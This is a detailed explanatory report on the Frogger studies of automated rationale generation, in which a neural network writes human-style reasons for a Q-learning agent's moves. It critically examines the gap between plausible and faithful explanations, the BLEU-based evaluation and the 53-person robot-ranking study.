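# Automated rationale generation in the Frogger studies: teaching a game-playing agent to explain its moves as a person would

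## The game, the agent and the idea of a human-sounding reason

Automated rationale generation is a technique in explainable artificial intelligence, the branch of AI research that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. A neural network learns to explain each action of another AI system in everyday English, as a person might after taking the same action. Upol Ehsan, Brent Harrison, Mark Riedl and colleagues, most of them at the Georgia Institute of Technology, developed the technique between 2017 and 2019 and tested it on a program that plays the arcade game *Frogger*. They came to call these explanations rationales. A rationale does not have to report how the program chose its move, and the researchers presented this freedom as what was new in their approach.

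### Frogger

*Frogger* appeared in arcades in 1981. The player steers a frog from the bottom of the screen to a row of landing spots at the top. The lower part of the screen is a road, where the frog dies if a vehicle hits it. The upper part is a river, which the frog crosses by hopping between floating logs; it drowns if it lands in the water. Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, used their own grid-based version of the game, in which the frog has five actions: up, down, left, right and standing still. In a sister study, *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language* (Harrison, Ehsan and Riedl, 2017), the obstacles follow a set pattern, shifting one square left or right at every time step, and the frog also dies if it leaves the board.

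Ehsan and Riedl (2020), in *Human-centered Explainable AI*, write that they chose Frogger because people pick it up easily and bring their own intuitions to it, while the workings of a reinforcement learning algorithm (one that learns by trial and error from rewards) are unintuitive to anyone outside the field. Georgia Tech reported in an April 2019 news item that the people who watched the game in the studies understood its aim and its simple moves, so they could judge whether a sentence on the screen justified what the frog had just done.

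*Frogger* also involves decisions that build on one another. Most earlier work on explainable AI had dealt with tasks such as classifying or captioning images, where the output depends only on the picture at hand. In *Frogger*, whether a hop onto a log is a good move depends on what it makes possible two hops later. The game is also Markovian, meaning that the present state of the board contains everything a player needs to choose the next action. *Learning to Generate Natural Language Rationales for Game Playing Agents*, a 2018 workshop paper by Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, presents this as an advantage because it makes the reasons for each action easy to separate. A game is far removed from a hospital or a rescue mission, but Ehsan and Riedl defend it as a first step because testing explanation systems in critical settings is risky as long as nobody understands how people respond to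 them.

### How the agent picks a move

The agent in the Frogger studies learned by tabular Q-learning. The method keeps a table with one row for every state of the game and one column for every action. Each entry, called a Q-value and written Q(s, a), is an estimate of the total reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s, with later rewards counting for less than early ones. After every move the algorithm corrects the entry it has just used:

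Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward the agent just received, s′ is the state it reached, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in that state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks future rewards, and α sets the size of the correction. Once the values in the table have settled, the agent plays by looking up the row for its current state and taking the action with the largest entry.

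A small example shows what such a row contains. Harrison and colleagues gave their agent +100 for reaching the goal, −10 for dying and −1 for any other move. The Q-values below apply those rewards, with a discount factor of 0.9, to a situation invented for this report, on a tiny board with a road and no river. The frog is two hops below the goal. One car occupies the square ahead of it, another is approaching from the left, and the way up is clear once the frog has stepped right or back.

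| Action | Q-value | Origin of the number |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 79.1 | one step, then two hops to the goal |
| Down | 70.2 | one step, then three hops to the goal |
| Up | −10 | collision with the car ahead |
| Left | −10 | collision with the car on the left |
| Stand still | −10 | the car from the left arrives |

The final hop into the goal is worth 100, and the hop before it is worth −1 + 0.9 × 100 = 89. The step to the right that leads there is worth −1 + 0.9 × 89 = 79.1, so the agent moves right.

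The real game has a very large number of possible boards, and a table needs a row for each state it distinguishes. Ehsan and Riedl report that the agent played effectively using a 7-by-7 window of squares around it instead of the full board.

### A true explanation and a plausible one

Suppose a spectator asks why the frog went right. In their 2017 paper, Ehsan and colleagues give two answers that a Q-learning agent could truthfully offer. The short one is that "the action had the highest Q value given this state". The long one refers to the many possible sequences of states and actions the agent has explored and to the repeated application of the Bellman update equation, the correction rule above. Neither is much use to a person who has never heard of a Q-value. The short answer also fits every move the trained agent makes, so it doesn't distinguish one move from another.

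A rationale for the same move reads differently. *Automated Rationale Generation* (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2019) defines a rationale as an explanation that justifies an action on the basis of how a human would think. In one sample from the paper's own system, the speaker says there were cars to the left and in front, so they "needed to move to the right to avoid them".

An explanation is plausible if it convinces the person who reads it, and faithful if it is true to the process that produced the action. The answer about the highest Q-value is faithful, but to a lay reader it is hardly an explanation at all. The sentence about the cars is plausible, and in the invented example it would also be close to the truth, since the low entries for up, left and standing still all stem from collisions. But a plausible explanation is not always faithful. Another version of the same system explained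 a move to the right as a way to be more centred on the board and so to have "more time to react if a car comes from either side". A human player might sensibly want this, but the Q-table does not represent reaction time, and a reader cannot check from the sentence whether the table's numbers happened to favour the centre. A reader who has only these two rationales cannot tell which is closer to the agent's computation.

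The 2017 paper says that rationalizations (its word for rationales) need not accurately reflect the true decision-making process, but must "give some amount of insight into what the agent is doing". The 2018 workshop paper by Ehsan and colleagues says that rationales do not reveal the true process; the 2019 version says they "do not necessarily reveal" it. Both later papers still hold that rationales provide insight into why an agent made a decision, which is a stronger claim than that they show what it is doing. A sentence that names the nearby cars and the direction of travel can help a spectator follow the play, whatever went on inside the agent. To explain why the agent moved, the sentence would need some connection with the agent's own computation. Joyce Chai, a computer scientist then at Michigan State University, gave the narrower reading in an interview with the computing magazine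 Communications of the ACM, saying that the rationales do not attempt to explain the underlying decision process but offer justifications that people can understand.

### Why a human-sounding reason

Ehsan and colleagues wrote in 2017 that people sometimes lack full conscious access to the reasons for their behaviour. When pressed for an explanation, they are then likely to come up with a plausible one on the spot, and the listener accepts it as giving some insight into the speaker's mind. The 2019 and 2020 papers cite the philosophers Ned Block and Jerry Fodor in arguing that communication can succeed even if the spoken reasoning corresponds to nothing consciously accessible in the brain process that led to the decision. On this reasoning, people who accept such explanations from one another may also accept them from machines.

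This is a reasonable account of what listeners accept, but a weaker reason to think they learn something true. A person's guess about someone else's motives, or even their own, has some chance of being right because human minds work in broadly similar ways. A Q-learning agent is different because, according to the 2017 paper, conventional learning algorithms do not learn to play *Frogger* as human players do. That difference made the game attractive as a test case, but it also makes a human reason a less reliable guide to the agent's behaviour.

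The 2017 paper lists three potential benefits of rationales. Because they resemble the way people communicate, they should be accessible and intuitive, especially to non-experts. They may also increase satisfaction, confidence, rapport and willingness to use autonomous systems. Third, the method gives up absolute accuracy to produce rationales in real time, which suits a person and a machine working together. This speed is an advantage only over methods that analyse the agent's decision in depth, since reading the largest number out of a Q-table is also quick. Where people need a deeper and more accurate account, other explanation or visualization techniques may have to supplement the rationales, according to the paper.

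The researchers' main practical example in 2017 is a non-expert who works with a robot on a search and rescue mission and wants to know why it has failed or done something odd. That person might then try again, give the learning algorithm more training or report a bug to the manufacturer. The last two responses require a reasonably accurate idea of what went wrong, which a rationale, as defined, does not guarantee. The 2018 workshop paper has a more modest example, computer-controlled companions in video games, whose unexpected behaviour can frustrate players. Those players may want only a believable reason for the behaviour.

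### From game symbols to English

The researchers borrowed their method for producing rationales from machine translation. Ehsan told Communications of the ACM that a system translating French into English maps one sequence of words onto another, and that the Frogger work treats the agent's internal state as the source language and English as the target.

The "internal state" in these papers is a source text that describes the game and contains no Q-values. The 2018 and 2019 papers use a string with one symbol for each square of the grid, showing what kind of object occupies it, followed by the frog's position, the most recent action and the number of lives left. In the workshop paper, this string is 261 symbols long. The 2017 version used the board before the move, the move itself and the board after it.

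An encoder-decoder network turns this string into a sentence. It consists of two recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and carry a running summary forward. The first, the encoder, reads the game symbols in order and compresses them into a fixed-length list of numbers called the context vector. The second, the decoder, starts from that vector and generates the sentence word by word, with each new word depending on those before it. Training uses many pairs of game strings and matching English sentences, and adjusts the network's weights to make the matching sentence a more probable output for each string.

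A single vector can hold only limited information about a whole board, so the network also uses a mechanism called attention. The encoder keeps a vector h₁, h₂, …, hₙ for each position in the input. Before writing its i-th word, the decoder computes a weight aᵢⱼ for every position j, where the weights add up to 1, and forms the weighted average cᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼhⱼ. The symbols for a nearby truck can therefore have a large weight when the next word is "truck" and almost none a few words later. The network learns the weighting from the training pairs. Harrison and colleagues used the same kind of network in the opposite direction, from English descriptions to states and actions, so that human advice could speed up an agent's learning on unfamiliar maps.

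Unlike a French sentence, which already contains the meaning its English translation should express, the game string contains only a board and a move. The reason for the move has to come from patterns in what people said in similar positions. This is also why the method does not depend on the type of agent. Ehsan and colleagues note in the 2019 paper that it works for any agent, however trained, as long as its states and actions can be written out as a sequence. However, if two agents make the same move on the same board for entirely different reasons, the generator receives identical input.

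### Thinking aloud

No collection of explained game moves existed, so the English half of the training pairs had to come from people. The researchers used a think-aloud protocol, in which people say what they are thinking while they carry out a task. People played Frogger and explained their actions out loud, speech recognition software transcribed the recordings, and the players themselves matched each remark to its action or checked the match. This produced two parallel corpora, one of states and actions and the other of spoken sentences, much like the paired texts used to train a translation system.

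Think-aloud data show what people say about their choices. If the researchers' observation about human reasons is correct, the players made up some of these plausible reasons on the spot. A network that imitates them would then learn how players justify a move, which may differ from how they chose it.

### The papers

The work appeared in four main papers over three years, the first as both a preprint and a conference version. The researchers used the term "rationalization" in the first paper and later replaced it with "rationale generation".

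- February 2017: the preprint of *Rationalization*, in which Ehsan and colleagues introduced the idea.
- 2018: the conference version of *Rationalization*, which Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2018) published at the Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society (AIES).
- November 2018: *Learning to Generate Natural Language Rationales for Game Playing Agents*, which Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2018) contributed to EXAG, a workshop on experimental AI in games, in Edmonton.
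- March 2019: *Automated Rationale Generation*, which Ehsan and colleagues presented at the Intelligent User Interfaces conference (IUI).
- February 2020: *Human-centered Explainable AI*, in which Ehsan and Riedl look back on the Frogger work as a case study.

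## 2017: a generator trained on sentences from a hand-written grammar

Ehsan and colleagues trained their first rationale generator on sentences that a program assembled by following a set of rules, called a grammar. They wrote the grammar to imitate the remarks of a small group of players they had recorded.

They did this mainly because free speech is hard to evaluate. A generated sentence can explain a move well without matching anything a player said, so comparing it with the recordings would count many good sentences as wrong. With a grammar, every sentence has a known rule behind it, so the researchers could check whether the network had produced the right kind of sentence. Ehsan and Riedl later described this stage of the project as an "existence proof", meant to show that the translation approach could produce satisfactory rationales at all.

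### From 225 remarks to a grammar

Twelve people from three continents made the think-aloud recordings, which yielded 225 pairs of an action and a remark, about 19 per player. That is very little data for training a neural network.

The researchers then coded the remarks, labelling each one by the type of thing it expressed. They used the coded remarks to build a grammar in Tracery, a tool for generating text. The user writes templates with placeholders, and Tracery replaces each placeholder with one of several options, which may contain further placeholders. Compton, Kybartas and Mateas illustrate this in *Tracery* with a template that begins "Detective #firstName# #surname# #sipped# the #coffee#". A Frogger template might be "I #moved# right because #vehicle# #blocked# the way". With three options for each placeholder, it would yield 27 sentences with the same meaning.

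Tracery has no model of the world that its sentences describe. Compton and the other two designers explain that it contains only the symbols and rewrite rules that the author supplies, and that an outside system must handle cause and effect. The researchers connected the Frogger grammar to the game by attaching conditions to its rules. Each rule applies to certain triples (s₁, a, s₂), where s₁ is the state before the move, a is the action, and s₂ is the state after it. A state consists of the frog's x and y coordinates and the current layout of the board. For instance, if a car occupies the square above the frog in s₁ and the action is "right", a rule about dodging a car could supply the sentence. Because the triple includes s₂, the sentence can also depend on the result of the move, which the agent had not yet observed when it chose the action.

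Such a grammar can be fairly varied. Harrison and colleagues built one by the same method for their sister study, and the most common sentence made up 2.2% of their 1,433 training examples. They acknowledge that natural speech is likely to vary more than their grammar did. The grammar also leaves out differences in players' reasoning. Two players may give different reasons for the same move on the same board, and one of them may be confused. The researchers had to decide which remarks deserved a rule and which situations the rule should cover, so everything the network later learned from the players' speech depended on their judgement.

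Accounts of the final corpus differ slightly. Ehsan and Riedl call it "semi-synthetic" because it contained both natural and artificial pairs. The original paper's description of training mentions only sentences from the grammar.

### Building the training and test sets

Ehsan and colleagues used the grammar to write a sentence for every possible triple on a map, rather than taking examples from games the agent had played. The examples therefore include moves that a trained agent would avoid as well as ones it would make. They then grouped the examples by the grammar rule that produced each sentence and set aside 20% of each group for testing, so the test set included every rule in roughly the proportion in which it applied on the map.

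Some rules apply far more often than others, and a network trained on the raw list would get too few examples of the rare ones to learn them. The researchers therefore set aside the test examples, then copied the remaining ones until each rule had 1,000. If a rule had produced 50 examples, 10 would go into the test set and the other 40 would appear 25 times each in training. Splitting the data before copying kept duplicates of test examples out of the training set.

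To keep the network from memorising these copies, the researchers added noise by replacing the contents of 30% of the map's rows, chosen at random, with a dummy value in both s₁ and s₂. Copies of the same example then usually had different rows missing, so the network had to find patterns that held when part of the board was absent. In some copies the missing rows must have included the one with the car that the sentence mentions, and the network had to learn to predict the sentence from the rest of the input.

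### The network and its input

The generator was an encoder-decoder network with attention, of the kind described in the previous section, with two layers of long short-term memory (LSTM) cells. An LSTM cell is a recurrent unit designed to carry information across long sequences, which is useful when the input contains two complete boards. At each step t it updates an internal memory c:

cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ

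Here ⊙ means multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry. The cell computes f and i from the current symbol and its own previous output, and their entries lie between 0 and 1. The cell keeps the old memory where f is close to 1 and adds the new material g where i is close to 1. Each layer in the Frogger network had a hidden size of 300, meaning its running summary was a list of 300 numbers. Training ran for 50 epochs, or passes through the training set.

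The generator's only input was the triple, with no Q-values or parameters of the agent's policy (the rule it uses to choose actions). In the invented Q-table in the previous section, "right" scored 79.1 and "down" scored 70.2. A generator that received that row could in principle learn to describe the choice as close. The 2017 generator could not, because close and obvious choices look the same in its input.

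It is less clear how much of the board the generator received. The 2017 texts describe the state as the frog's coordinates and the layout of the grid. In 2020, Ehsan and Riedl wrote that the generator in this first phase had the same 7-by-7 window as the agent. The difference affects how easily the generator could handle a new map, since a window around the frog does not include the frog's position on the map.

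### How the researchers marked a sentence

The network may write a sentence that the grammar never would. To score it, Ehsan and colleagues first had to work out which rule it belonged to. They compared it with all the sentences that the grammar could generate and picked the closest one, using a measure from machine translation called BLEU. Papineni (2002) presents BLEU as a way to estimate how close a machine translation is to a professional human one. In its usual form it is

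BLEU = BP × (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the output's words that also occur in the reference sentence, p₂ is the share of its two-word sequences that do, and so on up to sequences of four words. BP, the brevity penalty, lowers the score of an output shorter than the reference. Identical sentences of four or more words score 1, and sentences with no words in common score 0.

Take an invented grammar with three rules and one sentence for each:

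- Dodge right: "I move right because a car is in front of me"
- Dodge left: "I move left because a car is in front of me"
- Wait: "I wait because a car is in front of me"

The test example comes from the first rule, and the network outputs "I move right because a truck is in front of me". Ten of the output's 11 words occur in the first sentence, as do 8 of its 10 two-word sequences, 6 of its 9 three-word sequences and 4 of its 8 four-word sequences. The two sentences are equally long, so BP is 1, and the score is (10/11 × 8/10 × 6/9 × 4/8)^(1/4), or about 0.70. The same calculation against the "wait" sentence gives about 0.42, so the closest rule is "dodge right".

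The researchers also set a threshold of 0.7, so that badly formed sentences would not earn credit by happening to resemble a rule. The example just clears it, with an unrounded score of 0.702. Its rule is also the one that produced the test sentence, so it counts as a match. Other outputs for the same test example would fare differently:

| Network's sentence | Closest rule | BLEU | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
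| I move right because a truck is in front of me | Dodge right | 0.70 | match |
| I went right because a truck is in front of me | Dodge right | 0.48 | below the threshold |
| I move left because a car is in front of me | Dodge left | 1.00 | wrong rule |
| I wait because a car is in front of me | Wait | 1.00 | wrong rule |

The second sentence is as good an explanation as the first, but changing two words is enough to make it fail. A real grammar would reduce this problem by offering many wordings for each rule, one of which might be closer. Still, to reach the threshold of 0.7, a sentence must nearly copy one that the grammar can produce.

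The third row shows why the comparison has to cover the whole grammar. If no "dodge left" rule existed, the sentence about moving left would score 0.74 against "dodge right" and count as a match, although it names the wrong direction. BLEU gives "left" and "right" no more weight than "because", so the method catches this kind of mistake only if the grammar contains a sentence that matches the mistaken one more closely.

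When several rules tie for the closest sentence, the researchers count a match if any of them is correct. Accuracy is the share of outputs that match.

### Results on the three maps

The researchers ran the test on three maps, with what they called obstacle densities of 25%, 50% and 75%. These are the percentages of the road filled with cars and of the river filled with logs. The frog stands on the logs, so a denser map has a harder road but an easier river, and the percentages do not form a simple scale of difficulty.

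They compared the generator with two baselines. The majority baseline always gives a sentence from the rule that applies most often on the map. The random baseline picks at random from the sentences the grammar can generate.

| Map | Network | Majority vote | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.777 | 0.168 | 0.00 |
| 50% | 0.687 | 0.204 | 0.00 |
| 75% | 0.80 | 0.178 | 0.00 |

The network beat both baselines on every map, and each difference was statistically significant (chi-squared test, p < 0.05). It matched the right rule about four times in five on two of the maps and about two times in three on the 50% map. Ehsan and colleagues do not explain why that map was the hardest. Each density had only one randomly generated layout, so the cause could be the density or that particular layout.

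Majority vote is the more useful comparison. Its score is roughly the share of test examples that belong to the most common rule, so no rule covered much more than a fifth of the examples for any map. A network that had learned only to repeat the most common kind of sentence would have scored about 0.2 or less.

The random baseline's scores are odd. A sentence from the grammar matches itself exactly, so it always clears the BLEU threshold and fails only if it comes from the wrong rule. If the baseline chose each of n rules equally often, it would be right in 1/n of cases on average, however common or rare each rule was on the map. Ten rules would give 0.10, and 50 would give 0.02. For the score to round to 0.00, the grammar would need more than 200 rules, and the researchers had only 225 remarks to base them on.

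A smaller grammar could produce the same result if nearly all of its possible sentences came from rules that seldom applied. For example, a rule with many placeholders might generate thousands of sentences but fit only a few positions. The random baseline might also have been scored by a stricter standard than the paper describes, such as matching the specific test sentence. Ehsan and colleagues take the low scores of both baselines as "a testament to the complexity of this problem", but they do not report the number of rules, so a score of 0.00 may reflect how the grammar distributes its sentences more than how hard the task is. The random column therefore adds little evidence for the network.

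The preprint and the published version also differ on outputs below the BLEU threshold. The preprint counts them as mismatches, whereas the published version says the researchers discarded them. Suppose the network writes 1,000 sentences, 200 of them score below 0.7, and 640 of the other 800 match the right rule. If the 200 count as mismatches, the accuracy is 640/1,000, or 0.64. If they are discarded, it is 640/800, or 0.80, but that figure covers only the sentences that resembled the grammar closely enough to keep.

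Both versions give the same accuracies. The two procedures would have produced different results unless every output cleared the threshold, so one of the descriptions is probably loosely worded. "Discard" might mean that the researchers threw the sentence out and marked the attempt as a failure. If they instead left those sentences out of the calculation, counting them as failures would lower the accuracies, but a reader cannot work out by how much because the published version does not give the number of outputs below 0.7.

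### From one map to another

All of these scores come from networks tested on the same map they were trained on. The test triples were new, but a held-out position may differ from a training position by a single step of the frog. The published paper says the results give evidence of generalization to unseen states. That is a fair claim for unseen positions on a known map, but a game-playing agent will often face a new map.

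In the preprint, Ehsan and colleagues also tested networks on maps other than the one they had trained on. Three maps allow six such pairings, and the accuracies were 0.124, 0.159, 0.453, 0.442, 0.674 and 0.732. For each score, the training map according to the table's labels is the test map according to the surrounding text, so readers can't tell whether training on a crowded map carries over better to a sparse one or the other way round.

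Some conclusions hold in either direction. Only one of the six scores, 0.732, is higher than the lowest score for a network tested on its own map. The two worst, 0.124 and 0.159, are lower than the majority-vote score on any of the three maps. The six scores average 0.43, compared with 0.75 for networks tested on the map they had trained on. So what the network learned carried over well in some pairings and hardly at all in others.

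One likely reason is the form of the input. A network that receives the frog's coordinates and the full layout can learn associations that hold only on one map, such as a link between a certain column and sentences about waiting. In their sister study, Harrison and colleagues reduced the state to a 3-by-3 square around the agent, partly to stop their network from linking remarks to unrelated regions of the board. If the Frogger generator had already used a 7-by-7 window in 2017, as Ehsan and Riedl recall, the frog's position on the map could not explain the weak scores.

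The published version leaves out the cross-map test and the accompanying caveat about obstacle density. It reports accuracies between 0.687 and 0.80, but not that accuracy could fall to 0.124 on a different map.

### Agreement with a grammar

A match in this test means that the network wrote the same type of sentence as the grammar would have. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that one can interpret the network's role as "learning to reproduce the grammar". On the three maps, the network was an imperfect copy of the grammar, which would itself have scored 100%.

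The 2017 experiment makes sense as a trial run. A grammar takes human effort to write and covers only the situations its writers thought of, while a network can in principle learn from unedited speech, as the researchers had it do in 2018. The 2017 result shows that an encoder-decoder network can learn which kind of remark goes with which kind of position when the connection is regular. It is weaker evidence about how well the network would learn from real players, whose remarks are less regular.

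A match also doesn't show that the sentence is a good one. If the researchers had written a rule that gave a poor reason for some move, the network would have earned a point for repeating it. No human readers were involved in the scoring. The published paper reports their opinions from a separate study, in which 53 people ranked three robots.

The test does not involve the agent's actual reasons. The examples cover every possible triple on the map, whether or not the agent would ever produce it, and the input contains nothing from the Q-table. The accuracies would stay the same if the table were filled with random numbers or the agent were deleted. The paper's abstract says that the method can "accurately generate rationalizations that describe agent behavior". Accuracy here means matching what a player might say in that position, as the researchers' rules represent it. Checking whether an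 explanation is faithful to the agent's choice would need a different test, such as changing the agent's Q-values and seeing whether the explanation changes with them.

### Translation in the other direction

In the sister study by Harrison and colleagues, English did influence how an agent behaved. Their network took a sentence as input and reconstructed the 3-by-3 state and the action it described. When a learning agent reached a new position, the program found the stored sentence that fitted it best and turned that sentence into a probability for each action. It then multiplied these probabilities by those from the agent's own Q-values, and gradually reduced the weight of the advice as the agent gained experience. Simulated players, rather than human teachers, supplied the moves, and a grammar supplied the sentences, using the correct rule 80% of the time in one training set and 60% in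 another. On three unfamiliar maps, agents with this advice learned faster than a plain Q-learner and generally faster than an agent that had the same demonstrations without the language. When moves could misfire at random, they were the only agents to settle on a stable policy for the 50% map within 25,000 games. Without misfires, the agent with the noisier advice did better than the other on two of the maps, which the researchers tentatively attribute to overfitting in the network trained on the cleaner data. The graphs show the best results from several settings of the advice weight, so they may somewhat overstate the method's benefit. A 2018 conference abstract of the same work gives 60% and 80% as the chance that the teacher's feedback is incorrect, the reverse of the longer paper. The longer paper's version is more believable, because under the abstract's version the agents would have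 learned from advice that was usually wrong.

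## 2018: people rank three robots that explain themselves differently

The test against the grammar involved no readers, so it could not show whether anyone would want to hear the generator's sentences. For the conference version of their paper, Ehsan and colleagues had 53 people watch three robots do the same job and rank them by how satisfied they were with the way each expressed itself. They hypothesized that people would find rationales more satisfying than other forms of explanation. The rankings supported this, but the robots differed in more than their form of explanation.

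### Robots that fetch food

The participants were between 22 and 64 years old, with an average age of 34. The researchers recruited them on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. About a fifth were women, and 91% lived in the United States.

The researchers asked participants to imagine that they were confined to a protective dome and depended on autonomous robots to bring them food. To get the food, the robots crossed a redrawn Frogger board with boulders among the obstacles. In a screenshot from the paper, the robot explains that it could not get through the boulders and needed to wait for a gap. The researchers call the scenario high-stakes, though the participants risked nothing and could not influence what the robots did.

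All three robots behaved identically and differed only in their output:

| Robot | Name in the study | Output | In words? | Gives a reason? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale robot | Robot A | sentences from the neural generator | yes | yes |
| Announcing robot | Robot B | the action, such as "I will move right" | yes | no |
| Numerical robot | Robot C | utility values | no | no |

Utility values are estimates like the Q-values in the earlier example. The researchers named the robots with letters so that a description such as "rationalizing robot" would not influence participants. However, they used the same letters for every participant, so the rationale robot was always A and the numerical robot was always C. Any tendency to associate A with first place would probably be weak, but it would have favoured the hypothesis.

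Participants watched six videos, three showing the robots succeeding and three showing them failing. The researchers used 12 presentation orders and aimed for the same number of people in each. Three robots can appear in six orders, and either the successes or the failures can come first, which would account for the 12. Participants then ranked the robots from first to third and justified the ranking in their own words.

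People ranked the robots once across all six videos, so the results do not show whether they valued the rationales more after a success or after a failure. This matters because the researchers' main practical example was a person who wants to know why a robot failed.

The sentences in the videos also may not have been typical of the generator's output. The researchers do not say how a generator trained on remarks about Frogger produced sentences about boulders, or whether they selected which sentences to show. In the grammar test, between a fifth and a third of its outputs did not match the right rule. If the videos contained only good sentences, the ranking would overstate how satisfying people would find its usual output.

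### The rankings

The rationale robot received the most first places, the announcing robot the most second places and the numerical robot the most third places. The researchers checked this pattern with a Friedman test, which adds up the ranks each option received and calculates how likely such unequal totals would be if people had no shared preference. The chi-square value was 45.481, with p < 0.001. For 53 people and three options, this value can range from 0, when the totals are equal, to 106, when everyone gives the same ranking. The participants therefore shared a clear preference but were far from unanimous.

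A follow-up test compared the robots in pairs, and all three differences were significant:

| Comparison | Ranked higher | p |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale and announcing | Rationale | 0.0059 |
| Rationale and numerical | Rationale | < 0.001 |
| Announcing and numerical | Announcing | < 0.001 |

The researchers do not report average ranks, but these statistics imply roughly 1.4 for the rationale robot, 2.0 for the announcing robot and 2.7 for the numerical robot. About half of the gap between the top and bottom robots lies between the announcing robot and the numerical one. Neither of those gave a reason, so that half reflects a preference for words over numbers.

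Comparing the rationale robot with the announcing robot is the more informative test of the hypothesis, because both used English but only the rationale robot gave reasons.

### What the participants wrote

Ehsan and colleagues also analysed the written justifications. They labelled the kinds of reason people gave, grouped the labels into themes and revised the groups until they agreed. Four themes described what made a rationale satisfying.

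Participants cited explanatory power most often. They wrote that the rationale robot showed them what it was doing and why, and one felt able to get into its mind. Another was disappointed that the announcing robot had explained almost nothing.

The second theme, relatability, was about the robot's apparent personality. One participant wrote that it felt like "a friend rather than a robot" and described a connection that the other two robots could not have offered. The third theme was playfulness, which the researchers call the robot's "ludic" quality. A participant found the robot entertaining and looked forward to its next remark.

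People disagreed on the last theme, adequate detail. Some preferred the announcing robot because it was simple, and one complained that the rationale robot "talks too much". Another wanted the two combined. The researchers concluded that a system has to balance detail against information overload.

These comments show what people noticed and valued, but they cannot show that viewers learned why the robot moved. The participant who felt able to get into the robot's mind was reading sentences from a separate network that had no access to the agent's Q-values. All three robots also behaved identically, so Robot A's personality did not reflect a different way of choosing moves.

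In their 2020 account, Ehsan and Riedl describe satisfaction as the only dimension the study measured. They list explanatory power, relatability and understandability among its important components, but not playfulness. Leaving out playfulness makes satisfaction sound closer to understanding than it did in the original comments, since a viewer can enjoy a playful remark without learning anything from it. The researchers also drew on the themes for the rating scales they used in 2019.

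### Reasons, length and personality

"I will move right" is short and neutral. A rationale for the same move adds a reason, but it is also longer and may sound worried, patient or cheerful. *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (2020), a guide to designing experiments on explanations, treats information content, tone and fidelity as separate things that an experimenter can vary. In the robot study, information content, tone and length all changed together.

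Adding two robots to the study could have separated these effects. One might chat without giving a reason, as in "Here I go, off to the right, wish me luck!" The other might give a reason in as few words as possible, as in "Right. Boulder ahead." If people had liked the chatty robot as much as the rationale robot, personality or length would be the more likely cause of their preference. If they had liked the terse robot as much, the more likely cause would be the reason itself.

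Length alone can affect how people judge an answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) varied the length of large language models' explanations and the uncertainty they expressed. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, so a study of explanations should control for length. This result does not prove that length drove the Frogger rankings, and the complaint about talkativeness shows that extra words can also count against a robot.

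A later experiment compared a robot that explained its moves with one that only announced them, but did not include a numerical robot. In *Explain yourself! Effects of Explanations in Human-Robot Interaction*, Ambsdorf, Munir and colleagues (2022) showed 92 people clips of two simulated robots playing Ultimate Tic-Tac-Toe, a game with nine small boards inside a larger one. Both robots chose their moves with the same reinforcement learning algorithm. In two of the three groups, one robot announced its moves while the other also justified them, using 12 hand-written rules. As in the Frogger work, the justifications were human reasons added after the robot had chosen its move.

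The viewers found the explaining robots more lively and human-like, but did not rate them as more competent, intelligent, likeable or safe. The evidence for "human-like" was modest, because the difference was significant only when Ambsdorf and colleagues pooled the results for the red and blue robots (p = 0.043). They measured impressions of the robots rather than satisfaction with their explanations, so the findings do not contradict the Frogger rankings. But the findings suggest that adding reasons can make a machine seem more like a person without making it seem better at its task.

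The Frogger researchers later found something similar when they reused the three-robot design with people who had no training in AI. These participants reliably ranked the rationale robot above the announcing one on only one of five questions, the one about friendliness (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, *The Who in XAI*, 2024).

### The missing truthful explanation

None of the three robots gave a truthful reason in plain words. The numerical robot displayed values from the agent's own decision process, but most viewers could not interpret them. The announcing robot described its move correctly and gave no reason for it. The rationale robot gave readable reasons, but they did not necessarily reflect how the agent chose its moves.

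A fourth robot could have put the agent's values into words. For the invented Q-table in the first section, it might have said, "I rated going right highest and going back almost as high. I expected much worse results from anything else." This is less vivid than a remark about nearby cars, but it is readable and matches the table.

Without such a robot, the study cannot show whether people prefer a plausible reason to a faithful one. The numerical robot gave an accurate account, but in one of the least readable forms. Its poor ranking is a good reason not to show raw utility values to the public, but little reason to give up faithfulness in explanations written in words.

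### Satisfaction and understanding

Participants did not have to predict a robot's next move, identify the cause of a failure or decide which jobs a robot could handle. Any of these tasks would have tested whether the rationales helped people understand the agent. For example, the researchers could have paused a video before a move and asked viewers what the robot would do next. If viewers of the rationale robot had predicted its moves more accurately than viewers of the announcing robot, the rationales would have conveyed something useful about its behaviour.

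In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) call for tests based on observable behaviour. They argue that ratings of confidence or understanding measure only what users think of an explanation, not how well it works for a given problem. They still consider such ratings useful alongside objective measures.

An experiment on retirement benefits shows that the two kinds of measure can give different results. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, had 189 people practise choosing the best age for someone to claim US Social Security. One group received useful explanations, such as that a person with a long lifespan should claim later to get higher monthly payments. A second group received empty ones, such as that claiming at 70 produces the most benefits for this individual. A third received none.

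In a later test without explanations, the group that had received useful explanations missed the best age by an average of 2.52 years per choice, compared with 3.05 years for the group given empty explanations and 2.87 for the group given none. The difference between the useful and empty groups was significant, but the two were about equally satisfied with the AI agent. A statistical test showed that their satisfaction ratings were within half a point of each other on a seven-point scale, though the result was only narrowly significant (p = 0.048). For perceived helpfulness, Shymanski and colleagues could show neither a difference nor equivalence.

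Each person in that experiment saw only one kind of explanation, whereas the Frogger participants could compare all three robots, which probably makes it easier to notice that a sentence lacks a reason. The benefit explanations were also meant to teach people a task, while the rationales accompanied an agent that people only watched. The experiment shows that satisfaction is a poor substitute for a test of what people have learned, but it does not imply that the Frogger rationales were empty.

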